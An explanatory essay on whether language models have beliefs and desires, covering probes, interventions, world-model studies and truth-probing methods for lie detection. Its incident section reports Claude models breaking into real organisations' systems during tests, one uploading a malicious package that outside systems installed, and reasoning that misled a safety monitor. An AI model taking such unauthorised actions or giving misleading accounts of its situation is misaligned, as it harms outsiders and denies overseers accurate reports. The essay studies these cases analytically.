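# Attributing beliefs, goals and minds to large language models

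## What it means to say that a language model believes or wants something

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a conversational system that runs on one. People who use chatbots, and often the people who build them, describe them as they would describe a person. They say that the model thinks the meeting is on Tuesday, wants to be helpful, or lied about running the tests. Philosophers call this everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions "folk psychology". Researchers disagree about whether its terms are literally true of language models. Some credit the models with human-like capacities, while others see shallow pattern matching. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace this dispute to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are.

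Suppose a traveller asks an airline's chatbot whether a ticket is refundable. The chatbot answers that it is, but under the fare rules it is not.

A chatbot that wrongly tells a traveller that a ticket is refundable might be mistaken, lying or playing a part. If it is mistaken, it believes the ticket is refundable and is trying to inform the traveller. If it is lying, it believes the ticket is not refundable and is trying to deceive the traveller for some purpose, such as closing the sale. If it is playing a part, like an actor speaking a ticket clerk's lines, it aims to produce what a helpful clerk would say, and its answer doesn't express a view of its own, though it may have one.

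The chatbot's answer is the same whether it is mistaken, lying or playing a role. The three explanations differ only in the beliefs and aims they attribute to it, and so in the predictions that follow. If someone pastes the fare rules into the conversation, a mistaken chatbot should correct itself. A lying chatbot already had that information and should change its answer only when the deception no longer serves its aims. A chatbot playing a role should change its answer when someone assigns it a new role, such as a blunt consumer advocate, even with no new information about the ticket. All three explanations could also be wrong. If a chatbot has nothing that deserves to be called a belief or an aim, its answer is false text, like a misprint in a timetable, and not a lie.

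### How a model produces its answer

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) briefly describes how a language model produces text. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a long list of numbers. At first, a token's numbers carry information only about that token. They then pass through many layers. In each layer, self-attention updates a token's numbers using those of the tokens before it, so the numbers for "ticket" can reflect an earlier "non-refundable". A small neural network then transforms the result further. From the last layer's output, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Many such rounds produce the chatbot's reply to the traveller.

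A model's activations are the temporary intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Its weights are the parameters that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. In pre-training, engineers run the model on existing text, compare its probabilities with the word that actually came next, and adjust the weights to improve the prediction. In fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and engineers adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of response more likely.

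Pre-training rewards a model for producing plausible continuations of text, with no direct reward for truth. Fine-tuning adds other rewards, but a rater who does not know the fare rules may well prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one.

Researchers have two main ways of looking inside a model. A probe is a classifier, usually a simple one, that they train to detect a property from the model's activations. For the ticket, they might record activations from thousands of conversations about refundable and non-refundable fares and train a probe to tell the two apart. If the probe succeeds on new conversations, the activations carry information about refundability, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers perform an intervention, editing the activations during a computation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this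 with grammar. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If editing the activations for "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" more likely than "apples", the researchers have evidence that the model uses what they edited.

### Two accounts of belief

Representationalists and interpretationists disagree about what would show that a chatbot believes a ticket is refundable. Representationalists might look for the belief by probing the model's internal states, but interpretationists would not start with a probe.

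Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) presents Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske as two of the view's main advocates. Fodor took the internal states to be sentences in a "language of thought". To count as a belief, such a sentence must be available for drawing inferences and for working out how to get what one wants. Philosophers sometimes say that a sentence available in this way is in the "belief box".

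Dretske began with simple systems that have the function of tracking a feature of the world. Some marine bacteria, for example, contain magnets that align with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, this guides the bacteria down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. The magnets represent the direction of safer water because their function is to indicate it. Since a thing can fail at its function, the magnets can also misrepresent that direction, and any account of a false answer must allow for such errors. Dretske did not think the bacteria had beliefs, because he thought beliefs required an integrated set of such indicators, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour. He regarded the question of how rich this set must be as largely one of terminology.

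Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them best explains its behaviour, whatever is inside it. Daniel Dennett observed that we can predict what a thing will do from physics, from its design, or by assuming that it will act rationally on certain beliefs and desires. He called the last method the intentional stance. If a woman boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on provisions, the belief that a hurricane may be coming explains all three acts and shows a pattern that physics would not reveal. For Dennett, to have the belief is to show a pattern of that kind. He accepted that a good enough chess machine therefore has beliefs.

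Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out, from behaviour alone, what the speaker means, believes and wants. On his view, a believer is any being that could be interpreted in this way. Both philosophers allowed that incompatible interpretations might fit the behaviour equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct.

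Goldstein and Levinstein state the core of interpretationism with a pair of definitions from Robert Stalnaker's book *Inquiry* (1984). Slightly simplified, they run:

- To desire P is to have a disposition towards actions that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs were true.
- To believe P is to have a disposition towards actions that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true.

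Belief and desire are each defined in terms of the other, so behaviour has to determine both at once. The single answer "refundable" settles little, because it would make sense from a chatbot that believes the ticket is refundable and wants to inform the customer, or from one that believes it is not and wants a sale. An interpretationist would therefore run the chatbot through many conversations to see whether it gives the false answer only before the customer has paid, and whether it answers differently when an airline employee asks. If it gives the false answer only where that helps a sale, lying would explain more of its behaviour than a mistake would.

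A representationalist would look for a state that represents whether the ticket is refundable, and examine what that state does. Suppose probes and interventions revealed a "not refundable" state that the model used elsewhere in the same conversation, for instance to work out what the traveller would lose by cancelling. That would be strong evidence against an honest mistake. It would not be enough to show that the model lied, because lying also requires the aim to deceive.

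The two inquiries will often give the same answer, but they can differ in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan and behaves in every way like a normal human, though nobody knows what is in his head and perhaps nothing there resembles a representation. Similarly, a chatbot could give perfectly coherent answers about refunds using only a huge patchwork of unrelated rules, with no internal state for refundability. The interpretationist can say it believes the ticket is refundable, but the representationalist has to deny it. In the opposite case, the probe finds a clear refundability state that does affect the output, but the answer changes whenever the traveller rewords the question. The interpretationist then has no pattern to capture, while the representationalist has at least a candidate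 for a belief, though a state that guides behaviour so erratically may not play the role that Fodor's account requires.

### Starting from theories or from conversations

Goldstein and Levinstein check language models against each of the conditions that existing theories place on representation, belief and desire, without choosing between these accounts. They find strong evidence that models represent the world, but leave open whether models have beliefs and desires.

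Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, begin with what anyone can observe ChatGPT doing. When asked for the capital of France, it understands the question and says that the answer is Paris. It also makes suggestions and corrects its mistakes. They then add principles that connect these observations to knowledge, belief and goals. They hold that whatever understands questions in English knows what English words mean, and that whatever reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it and believes what it knows. They also hold that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", a claim they call the Whole Hog Thesis.

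Cappelen and Dever differ from interpretationists because they offer the behaviour as evidence of a mind and do not claim that it makes up a mind. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that Jones did it, even though he could be innocent. Likewise, they argue, it is no objection that something could in principle behave like a person and have no mind. They also hold that the answer to whether a model has a mind does not depend on its inner workings. Goldstein and Levinstein take almost the opposite view and expect the question to be easier for representationalists, because researchers have far better access to a model's insides than to a brain's.

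Much then depends on how far we can trust the opening observation. Cappelen and Dever argue that people are superb at detecting minds and, if pressed for a figure, would say we are right well over 99% of the time. Even ELIZA, an early chatbot that worked by simple rules, fooled people only briefly. They consider the worry that people may instead be detecting something that usually accompanies a mind, such as being human, in which case their good record would not carry over to machines. They reply that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with bodies quite unlike ours. This helps show that we aren't just detecting human bodies, but it is less help with conversation, because the fictional creatures still talk as minded beings do, and pre-training selects for text that reads like human text whether or not a mind produces it. Fluent talk therefore seems to be weaker evidence of a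 mind when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from a stranger. Cappelen and Dever would ask the sceptic to name what the chatbot lacks and show that minds require it, and much of their book examines proposals of this kind.

One weakness of the theory-first method is that its theories came from thinking about humans and other animals. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) endorses Cappelen and Dever's complaint that traditional philosophical views contain human-centred assumptions. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that models may reveal flaws in existing theories of representation, or may differ so much from familiar minds that there is no definite answer to whether our concepts apply to them.

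Cappelen and Dever argue that a chatbot has beliefs and goals of some kind. Even someone who accepts their whole argument still has to explain the ticket by finding out whether the chatbot was mistaken, lying or playing a part.

### Why the attributions matter

Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caring whether language models have beliefs and desires. First, people make sense of one another mainly by attributing beliefs and desires, and as they interact more with chatbots, it is worth knowing whether this approach works there too or is only an elaborate metaphor. Second, the answer bears on moral standing. On one important view, a being can suffer harm because it has desires that events can frustrate. Moral standing may also require something more, such as consciousness, but desires would be part of the case for it. Third, the answer matters for AI safety. The fear that powerful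 systems will pursue goals that conflict with ours assumes that they have goals and a view of how to achieve them.

Incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models show how quickly the safety question leads to the philosophical one. In July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed most of this conduct to a "false belief" that everything within reach belonged to the exercise, which in the terms of the ticket example means the models were mistaken. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment.

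In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment, which added a fourth incident and withdrew that verdict. The company regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had said it believed. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated. But when researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real for about 1% of its actions.

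The researchers also edited the transcript and re-ran the model from chosen points. Just before the model committed to the upload, adding stronger signs of a real internet raised the share of runs in which it wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went ahead stayed at about 45%. This is hard to reconcile with the July explanation on Stalnaker's definitions, because a system that believed it was in a simulation and wanted to avoid harming outsiders should have acted differently as the evidence changed. But adding a line that stated outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped every upload by the original route, which doesn't fit the view that the model knew all along and was indifferent. Anthropic settled on the terms "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of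 being misleading.

Tools that turn a model's activations into words gave a further hint. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the tools' output contained a signal that it was real. The tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a different company, provides a contrast. In follow-up questioning, it said that the company was real 89% of the time and that the attack was authorised 75% of the time. Adding a registration record for a long-established business barely changed how often it acted against the target (67% instead of 69%). A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the user's turn cut it to zero. Attributing to the model a belief that the attack was authorised therefore predicts what it does when conditions change,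 which is the kind of support an interpretationist asks for.

What engineers should fix depends on which attribution is right. If the models were honestly mistaken, an isolated test environment and an accurate prompt would solve most of the problem. If they were reckless, their training should change. A model's stated beliefs can also mislead monitors. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcript included the model's reasoning, which contained repeated statements that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about half.

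## Whether a model's internal states represent the world

For a representationalist, a chatbot can be mistaken or lying about a ticket only if some state inside it represents the ticket as refundable or not. Goldstein and Levinstein look for such states among a model's activations. The theories they draw on supply five conditions. A representation should:

- carry information about what it represents;
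- help to cause the system's behaviour;
- take part in ordinary patterns of reasoning;
- belong to a set of states whose relations mirror the relations among the things represented;
- result from a process of selection, as an animal's perceptual states result from evolution.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions. They add that a system can meet some of them to different degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet those slightly.

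### Information and causes in Othello-GPT

Smoke carries information about fire because fire is more probable where there is smoke. Dretske set a stricter standard, that a state carries information about a fact only if the fact is certain given that state and the right background conditions. Probes test whether a model's activations carry information of this kind.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, Othello-GPT, a small language model trained to continue games of Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. A square can therefore change colour several times, and the list of moves does not directly show its current colour. The model's training data consisted only of lists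 of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", from 20 million games of random legal play, without the rules or any description of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

The researchers then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to predict from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. Probes on an untrained copy of the network were wrong about 26% of the time, so most of the information came from training.

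These probes were small neural networks. Simpler linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, never got below a 20% error rate, so the neural-network probes might have been computing part of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg reduced this concern in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes then worked. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, give the error rate of these linear probes as under 10%.

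An accurate probe does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine that Othello-GPT's activations stored only the list of moves. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello during training, replay the game and report the board, even though the model never represented it. Alternatively, the model might represent the board in one part of its activations while the probe detects a trace of it elsewhere that does not affect the choice of move.

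Li and colleagues edited the model's internal board to test whether the model uses it. They chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour, repeating the edit in later layers because those layers partly restored the original board. Then they compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Over 1,000 test cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, they used edited boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have copied its answers for those boards from training games. For this one small model, the evidence that an internal board carries information and guides behaviour is very strong.

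In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues published circuit-tracing studies of a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Circuit tracing follows the intermediate steps from a particular input to an output. Goldstein and Levinstein report that when the model wrote rhyming verse, features for the rhyming word became active before it wrote the line leading to that word. It answered some questions by combining facts stored separately. The same core features were active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and language-specific parts handled only the final translation. These findings go further than the Othello edits because they show representations working together in a general-purpose model. But each trace explains only one input, so it takes many traces to show that a mechanism is typical.

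### Reasoning and coherent world models

Fodor thought that a representation must also influence behaviour in the way folk psychology would lead us to expect. Goldstein and Levinstein connect this condition with research on "world models", meaning internal representations, consistent across contexts, of how some part of the world works.

Some of their evidence is encouraging. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences produced by processes with hidden states. The activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. Musker and Pavlick (2023) asked GPT-4 whether various objects counted as, say, a mop. Its answers, like those of human subjects, depended more on an object's physical structure than on its maker's purpose. Musker and Pavlick hesitate to conclude that GPT-4 builds causal models, since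 they had only its answers as evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein also concede that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, and that representing the board is therefore still some way from understanding physical causes.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed contrary evidence in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They point out that predicting legal moves can be very easy. On a Connect Four board 1,000 rows tall, a program that picks a column at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time without keeping any record of the board. A better test is to take two sequences that lead to the same situation and check whether the model allows the same continuations after both.

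They applied this test to models trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models' predicted turns were almost always legal. But the model trained on random walks scored only 0.50 for consistency on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes scored 0.10 or less. A street map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. When the researchers forced detours by replacing 10% of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%.

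In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the random-walk model's internals and found an accurate map. At 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. They also edited the activations to "teleport" the taxi to a different intersection one move from its destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the model then chose the correct turn for the new position, which it never did without the edit.

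The bad routes had another cause. The model packs about 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activations, where their representations overlap. Training almost never included long rides that are still far from the destination. On these rides, the signal for the true intersection weakens and another intersection's can become stronger. The model may then make a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the consistency score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

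This shows that the random-walk model's bad routes didn't mean it had a bad map, though a score of 0.69 leaves many failures. The models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes still seem to have bad maps, since fewer than one in five of their intersections met the same 90% standard. Vafa and colleagues had found a similar difference in Othello, where the model trained on random games did well on their tests and a model trained on championship games did badly. Whether a model develops a coherent world model seems to depend heavily on its training data.

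They also gave general-purpose language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but scored only 0.21 for consistency when different sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements. These scores measure only behaviour, and the taxi model shows how hard it is to infer an incoherent representation from incoherent behaviour.

According to Millière and Buckner, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that Othello-GPT relies on a large collection of narrow and sometimes conflicting rules rather than a single compact procedure. This is compatible with the successful edits, since many small rules can feed into or draw on one representation of the board, but it makes the model's processing look less like ordinary reasoning from a few general principles. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves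 to find a good one. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and found error rates below 0.1% for one move but roughly 3% to 6% for two moves in a row, even with the largest training set. The result is a hint that the models have trouble looking ahead, though it measures whether moves are legal, not whether they are good strategy.

Berglund and colleagues described a more basic failure, the "reversal curse", in which a model can handle "A is B" but fail with "B is A", whereas a person who believes one will normally accept the other. The wider question is whether neural networks can recombine ideas systematically, as someone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network that matched human accuracy at recombining words in new instructions, but Millière and Buckner report that later critics found it failed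 on trivial variations. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that language models can form a general circuit for syllogisms, but that conflicting knowledge about the world sometimes overrides it. People make similar errors. There is therefore some evidence that models reason in the ordinary sense, but it is patchy and much weaker than the evidence that they have representations and use them.

### Structure and selection

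A street map represents a city partly because distances on the paper mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick (2022) looked for similar structure in GPT-3. Given examples of text grids in which a single "1" lay to the north or east, the model correctly labelled southern and western positions. Given numerical codes for shades of red, it could also match codes to shades of blue. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that simple probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2, a model trained only on text.

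Many things share the same structure, however, so a match alone cannot settle what a state represents. The model must also use the match. Beckmann and colleagues could predict the latitude and longitude of intersections almost perfectly from the taxi model's activations, but they did not show that the model used those coordinates. They did show that it used a separate "goal compass", which encodes the direction of the destination. When they fixed the compass to point north or south, the taxi went that way. Millière and Buckner consider it more controversial whether general-purpose language models use such matches with the real world.

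Selection matters because, as with the bacteria's magnets, a state can misrepresent only if it has a function it can fail to perform. For example, flies and the occasional bee might trigger the same state in a frog's brain. If that state had no function, it would represent "fly or bee" and never be mistaken. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan hold that natural selection supplies the function. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays the same role for a language model, because it keeps weight changes that reduce errors. These changes are not random, as mutations are, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why that should matter.

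This argument by analogy depends on what training selects for. In Othello-GPT, keeping track of the board improves predictions, so training plausibly favours it. Pre-training on ordinary text has no such direct link to the truth. Mollo and Millière (2025) therefore look for one in fine-tuning, where raters can reward factual accuracy, though only as far as they can recognise it.

Given some standard of correctness, researchers can test for misrepresentation. Millière and Buckner suggest taking a case where a model wrongly gives a singular subject a plural verb, checking whether a probe decodes the subject as plural, and seeing whether correcting that internal state corrects the verb. The repairs to the taxi model come close to this test. In about a quarter of its illegal moves, the representation of a wrong but partly similar intersection had become the most active one, and removing that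 representation cut the probability of an illegal move by about half. These errors are good candidates for cases of misrepresentation.

### Three sceptical arguments

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on text cannot connect words to the world. They imagine a highly intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people at either end. One of the people then invents a catapult and describes it in a message. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot understand the message because it has never seen a catapult or anything else on the islands.

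Goldstein and Levinstein reply that text about cats is itself an effect of cats, so a causal chain runs from cats to a model's activations. They also argue that representation does not require direct causation. A barometer represents a coming storm even though the storm does not cause the reading; a fall in air pressure causes both. And a capable octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Shai and colleagues' work on hidden states supports this last reply, at least for simple artificial processes. The objection also applies only to models that take only text as input, and many current models process images.

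Bender and colleagues (2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" for the view that language models only reproduce statistical patterns in text. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan makes the point more carefully in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). A person who answers "Burundi" when asked which country is south of Rwanda is making a claim about Africa. In his view, a language model given the same question is really being asked which words are likely to come next, and knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word is not the same as knowing where Burundi is.

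Predicting words is different from representing the world, but a model could do the first by means of something like the second. Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer from a model's training in next-word prediction that prediction is all it does. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move, and it came to do so using an internal representation of the board. Shanahan anticipates that training may produce unexpected mechanisms, but says that they cannot be sensitive to truth, because the bare model cannot check its words against an outside world. He is willing to say that a model contains knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but Othello-GPT can work out the position in a game that nobody has recorded, which an encyclopedia can't do.

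His argument is therefore more about belief than representation. He allows that talk of belief becomes more compelling when a model is part of a larger system that consults outside sources and corrects itself. Othello-GPT can't show whether a model is sensitive to truth itself, because every game in its training data was legal, whereas in ordinary text the likely continuation is often false. Researchers have tried to test that sensitivity separately with probes for truth.

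Memorization is the easiest sceptical explanation to test. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves, retrained Othello-GPT without any games that began with it, and still found an error rate of only 0.02%. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a network on clock-style addition, in which nine plus five makes two. The network first memorized its training examples and failed on new ones. With much more training, it developed a general method, equivalent to moving around a circle, and then lost the memorized answers.

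These results show that such networks can go beyond memorization, but not that a chatbot has done so on any given topic. Large models store some passages word for word, and small changes to a familiar problem can make their performance collapse. Goldstein and Levinstein cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which GPT-4o and similar models failed on simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle. A chatbot that calls a ticket refundable may be repeating a phrase common on airline websites. To find out, researchers would have to vary the fare rules and see whether the chatbot's internal states and answers change with them.

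### Meaning without a mind

Whether a model has a mind is a separate question from whether its output means anything. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who knows no French reading French sentences aloud phonetically. The person has a mind, but it is unclear whether what they say means anything. A photocopier, by contrast, produces meaningful pages without having a mind.

Alison Gopnik and others compare language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this into the view that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that their words inherit meaning from human writing. Even new sentences can inherit meaning this way. If a program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Plato", the result is false but meaningful, because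 the program preserves the sentence's structure. Language models do something similar on a much larger scale.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts about them. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no human text had used it for him. A model can also draw a new picture from keyboard characters and name its parts, in which case even the things named are new.

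They consider four groups of people whose intentions might give the new name its reference:

- The raters involved in fine-tuning might supply it, but models without fine-tuning can probably do the same task.
- The model's developers might supply it, but they may have built the model only to measure how probable sentences are.
- The user might supply it, but a random text generator could have produced the same prompt by chance.
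- The reader might supply it, which they find the most promising answer. But then a frog whose croak sounded like "rain", and which croaked only before rainy days, would seem to be speaking English.

Lederman and Mahowald offer a simpler solution, but only on the condition that interpretationism is true. If a model's behaviour is best explained by an intention to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight", then it has that intention, and the name refers to him for the usual reason. Jessica Pepp (2025) suggests a possible middle way: a model might have a more basic ability to keep a particular thing in mind, without full intentions. According to Millière and Buckner, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that language models link things to their attributes with internal tags. If such a tag tied "Marion Starlight" to the model's representation of Robespierre, it would explain how the name stays attached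 to him throughout the story, whether or not the model intended anything by it.

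## When an internal state counts as a belief, and what a lie detector needs

A chatbot can represent a ticket as refundable without believing it is, for instance while writing a story. To believe it, the chatbot must treat the claim as true. Economists who want to know what a person treats as true, and how firmly, can pay the person for accuracy.

One such payment uses the Brier score, which Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts in 1950. Someone who reports that a claim has probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Take a person whose credence, or degree of belief, is 0.7:

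- Reporting 0.7 pays 0.91 if the claim is true and 0.51 if it is false, so the person expects 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79.
- Reporting 1 pays 1 or nothing, so the person expects 0.70.
- Reporting 0.5 pays 0.75 either way.

A person with credence p who reports x expects to earn (p − x)² less than they would by reporting p, so anyone who wants the money does best by reporting honestly.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this cannot work on a language model. A model can't receive the money and may not care about it. The payment reveals a person's belief only because we already know that the person wants money, and we don't know what a model wants, if it wants anything. Bets fail for the same reason. Models now also act as agents that use tools, which gives researchers more behaviour to study than in 2024, but we still don't know what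 the models want.

Researchers can look inside the model, and they can start each test with a model that has no memory of earlier tests. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal mark of truth, meaning a way the model tags a sentence as true or false and uses that tag to determine what it writes.

### Two early attempts

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) looked for such a mark with a supervised probe, which learns from labelled examples. They gave a language model about 6,000 true and false statements on six subjects, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and recorded its activations at the end of each statement. They trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, where the probes did well at distinguishing true statements from false ones.

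Burns and colleagues (2022) used no labels. They reasoned that a model that takes a statement to be true should take its negation to be false. Call a statement x⁺, its negation x⁻, and the probabilities that the probe assigns to them p(x⁺) and p(x⁻). Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity as small as possible:

(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. The formula doesn't use any information about which statements are true, yet the resulting probes were often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This raised the hope of detecting when a model registers a statement as true but calls it false.

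*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested both methods on the model LLaMA 30B by adding negated sentences, such as "The Earth doesn't orbit the Sun". On common facts, the accuracy of the supervised probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after training that included other negated sentences. A probe would make such errors if it responded to the association between "Earth" and "Sun" but not to "doesn't". The unsupervised probes met their training target almost perfectly by detecting something other than truth that flips under negation, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, little better than guessing.

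Researchers can easily add negated sentences to their data, but other features are harder to rule out. For example, if a model believes the truth about 950 of 1,000 well-settled test statements, a probe that tracks its beliefs perfectly scores 95%. If most educated people also accept the truth about 950, a probe that tracks "most educated people accept this" scores 95% too. If the two sets of 50 errors don't overlap, the probes disagree about 100 statements, but their scores don't show which one tracks belief.

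The formula from Burns and colleagues does not separate the belief probe from the opinion probe either. Suppose most educated people think that Napoleon was unusually short, and the model believes that he wasn't. For "Napoleon was unusually short" and its negation, the belief probe outputs 0.05 and 0.95, while the opinion probe outputs 0.95 and 0.05. The formula gives 0² + 0.05² = 0.0025 for both probes.

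It also distorts degrees of belief. A model with credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.4 in its negation would be perfectly consistent, but a probe that reported them would receive a penalty of 0.16, so training pushes the probe towards 0 and 1. Even with better-calibrated probes, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the probabilities as estimates of how strongly the model's internal states support a claim, not as direct readings of its credences.

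### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that researchers had been training probes without a clear account of what they were looking for. They proposed that a belief-like representation, an internal state that can usefully be treated as a belief, should meet standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires that what a probe decodes be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. If beliefs are worth attributing to a model at all, true ones should help explain why it performs so well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this requirement to the position of Davidson's interpreter, who has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether there are chairs in the room. The model may still be wrong about less obvious things, such as a fare rule. Researchers can test accuracy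 only on undisputed statements, which excludes "humans have free will" and most of economics. Among these, the true statements are nearly always the ones that are widely accepted and easy to confirm online, which is why the opinion probe scores 95%.

Coherence requires decoded beliefs to be logically consistent and credences to obey the laws of probability. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should receive the same verdict. If the verdict changed with the wording, it would be unclear what the model believed. The method should also work on compound sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the probabilities of the two should add up to 1. But public opinion can be just as coherent as belief,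 as the Napoleon example shows.

Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects, so that a probe developed on cities and numbers also works on job applicants. Without uniformity, researchers could not read a model's beliefs about questions whose answers they don't already know, which is where a lie detector would be most useful. Many probes look for a single direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a finding by Marks and Tegmark (2023) that this direction could differ even between simple statements about cities and their negations. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later found that the directions were more consistent in more capable models, and that probes trained on simple statements could also work on logical transformations of them.

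The use criterion requires that the model rely on the representation, as it would on a belief, to produce its output. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers edit its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. More generally, replacing true beliefs with false ones should make a model worse at whatever it is doing.

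When researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, they knew exactly which moves the edit would make legal. Changing a belief has no such fixed effect on what a model writes, because the effect depends on what the model is trying to do, which researchers often don't know. For example, true beliefs help both a model that is trying to inform people and one that is trying to deceive them, but the two will write opposite things.

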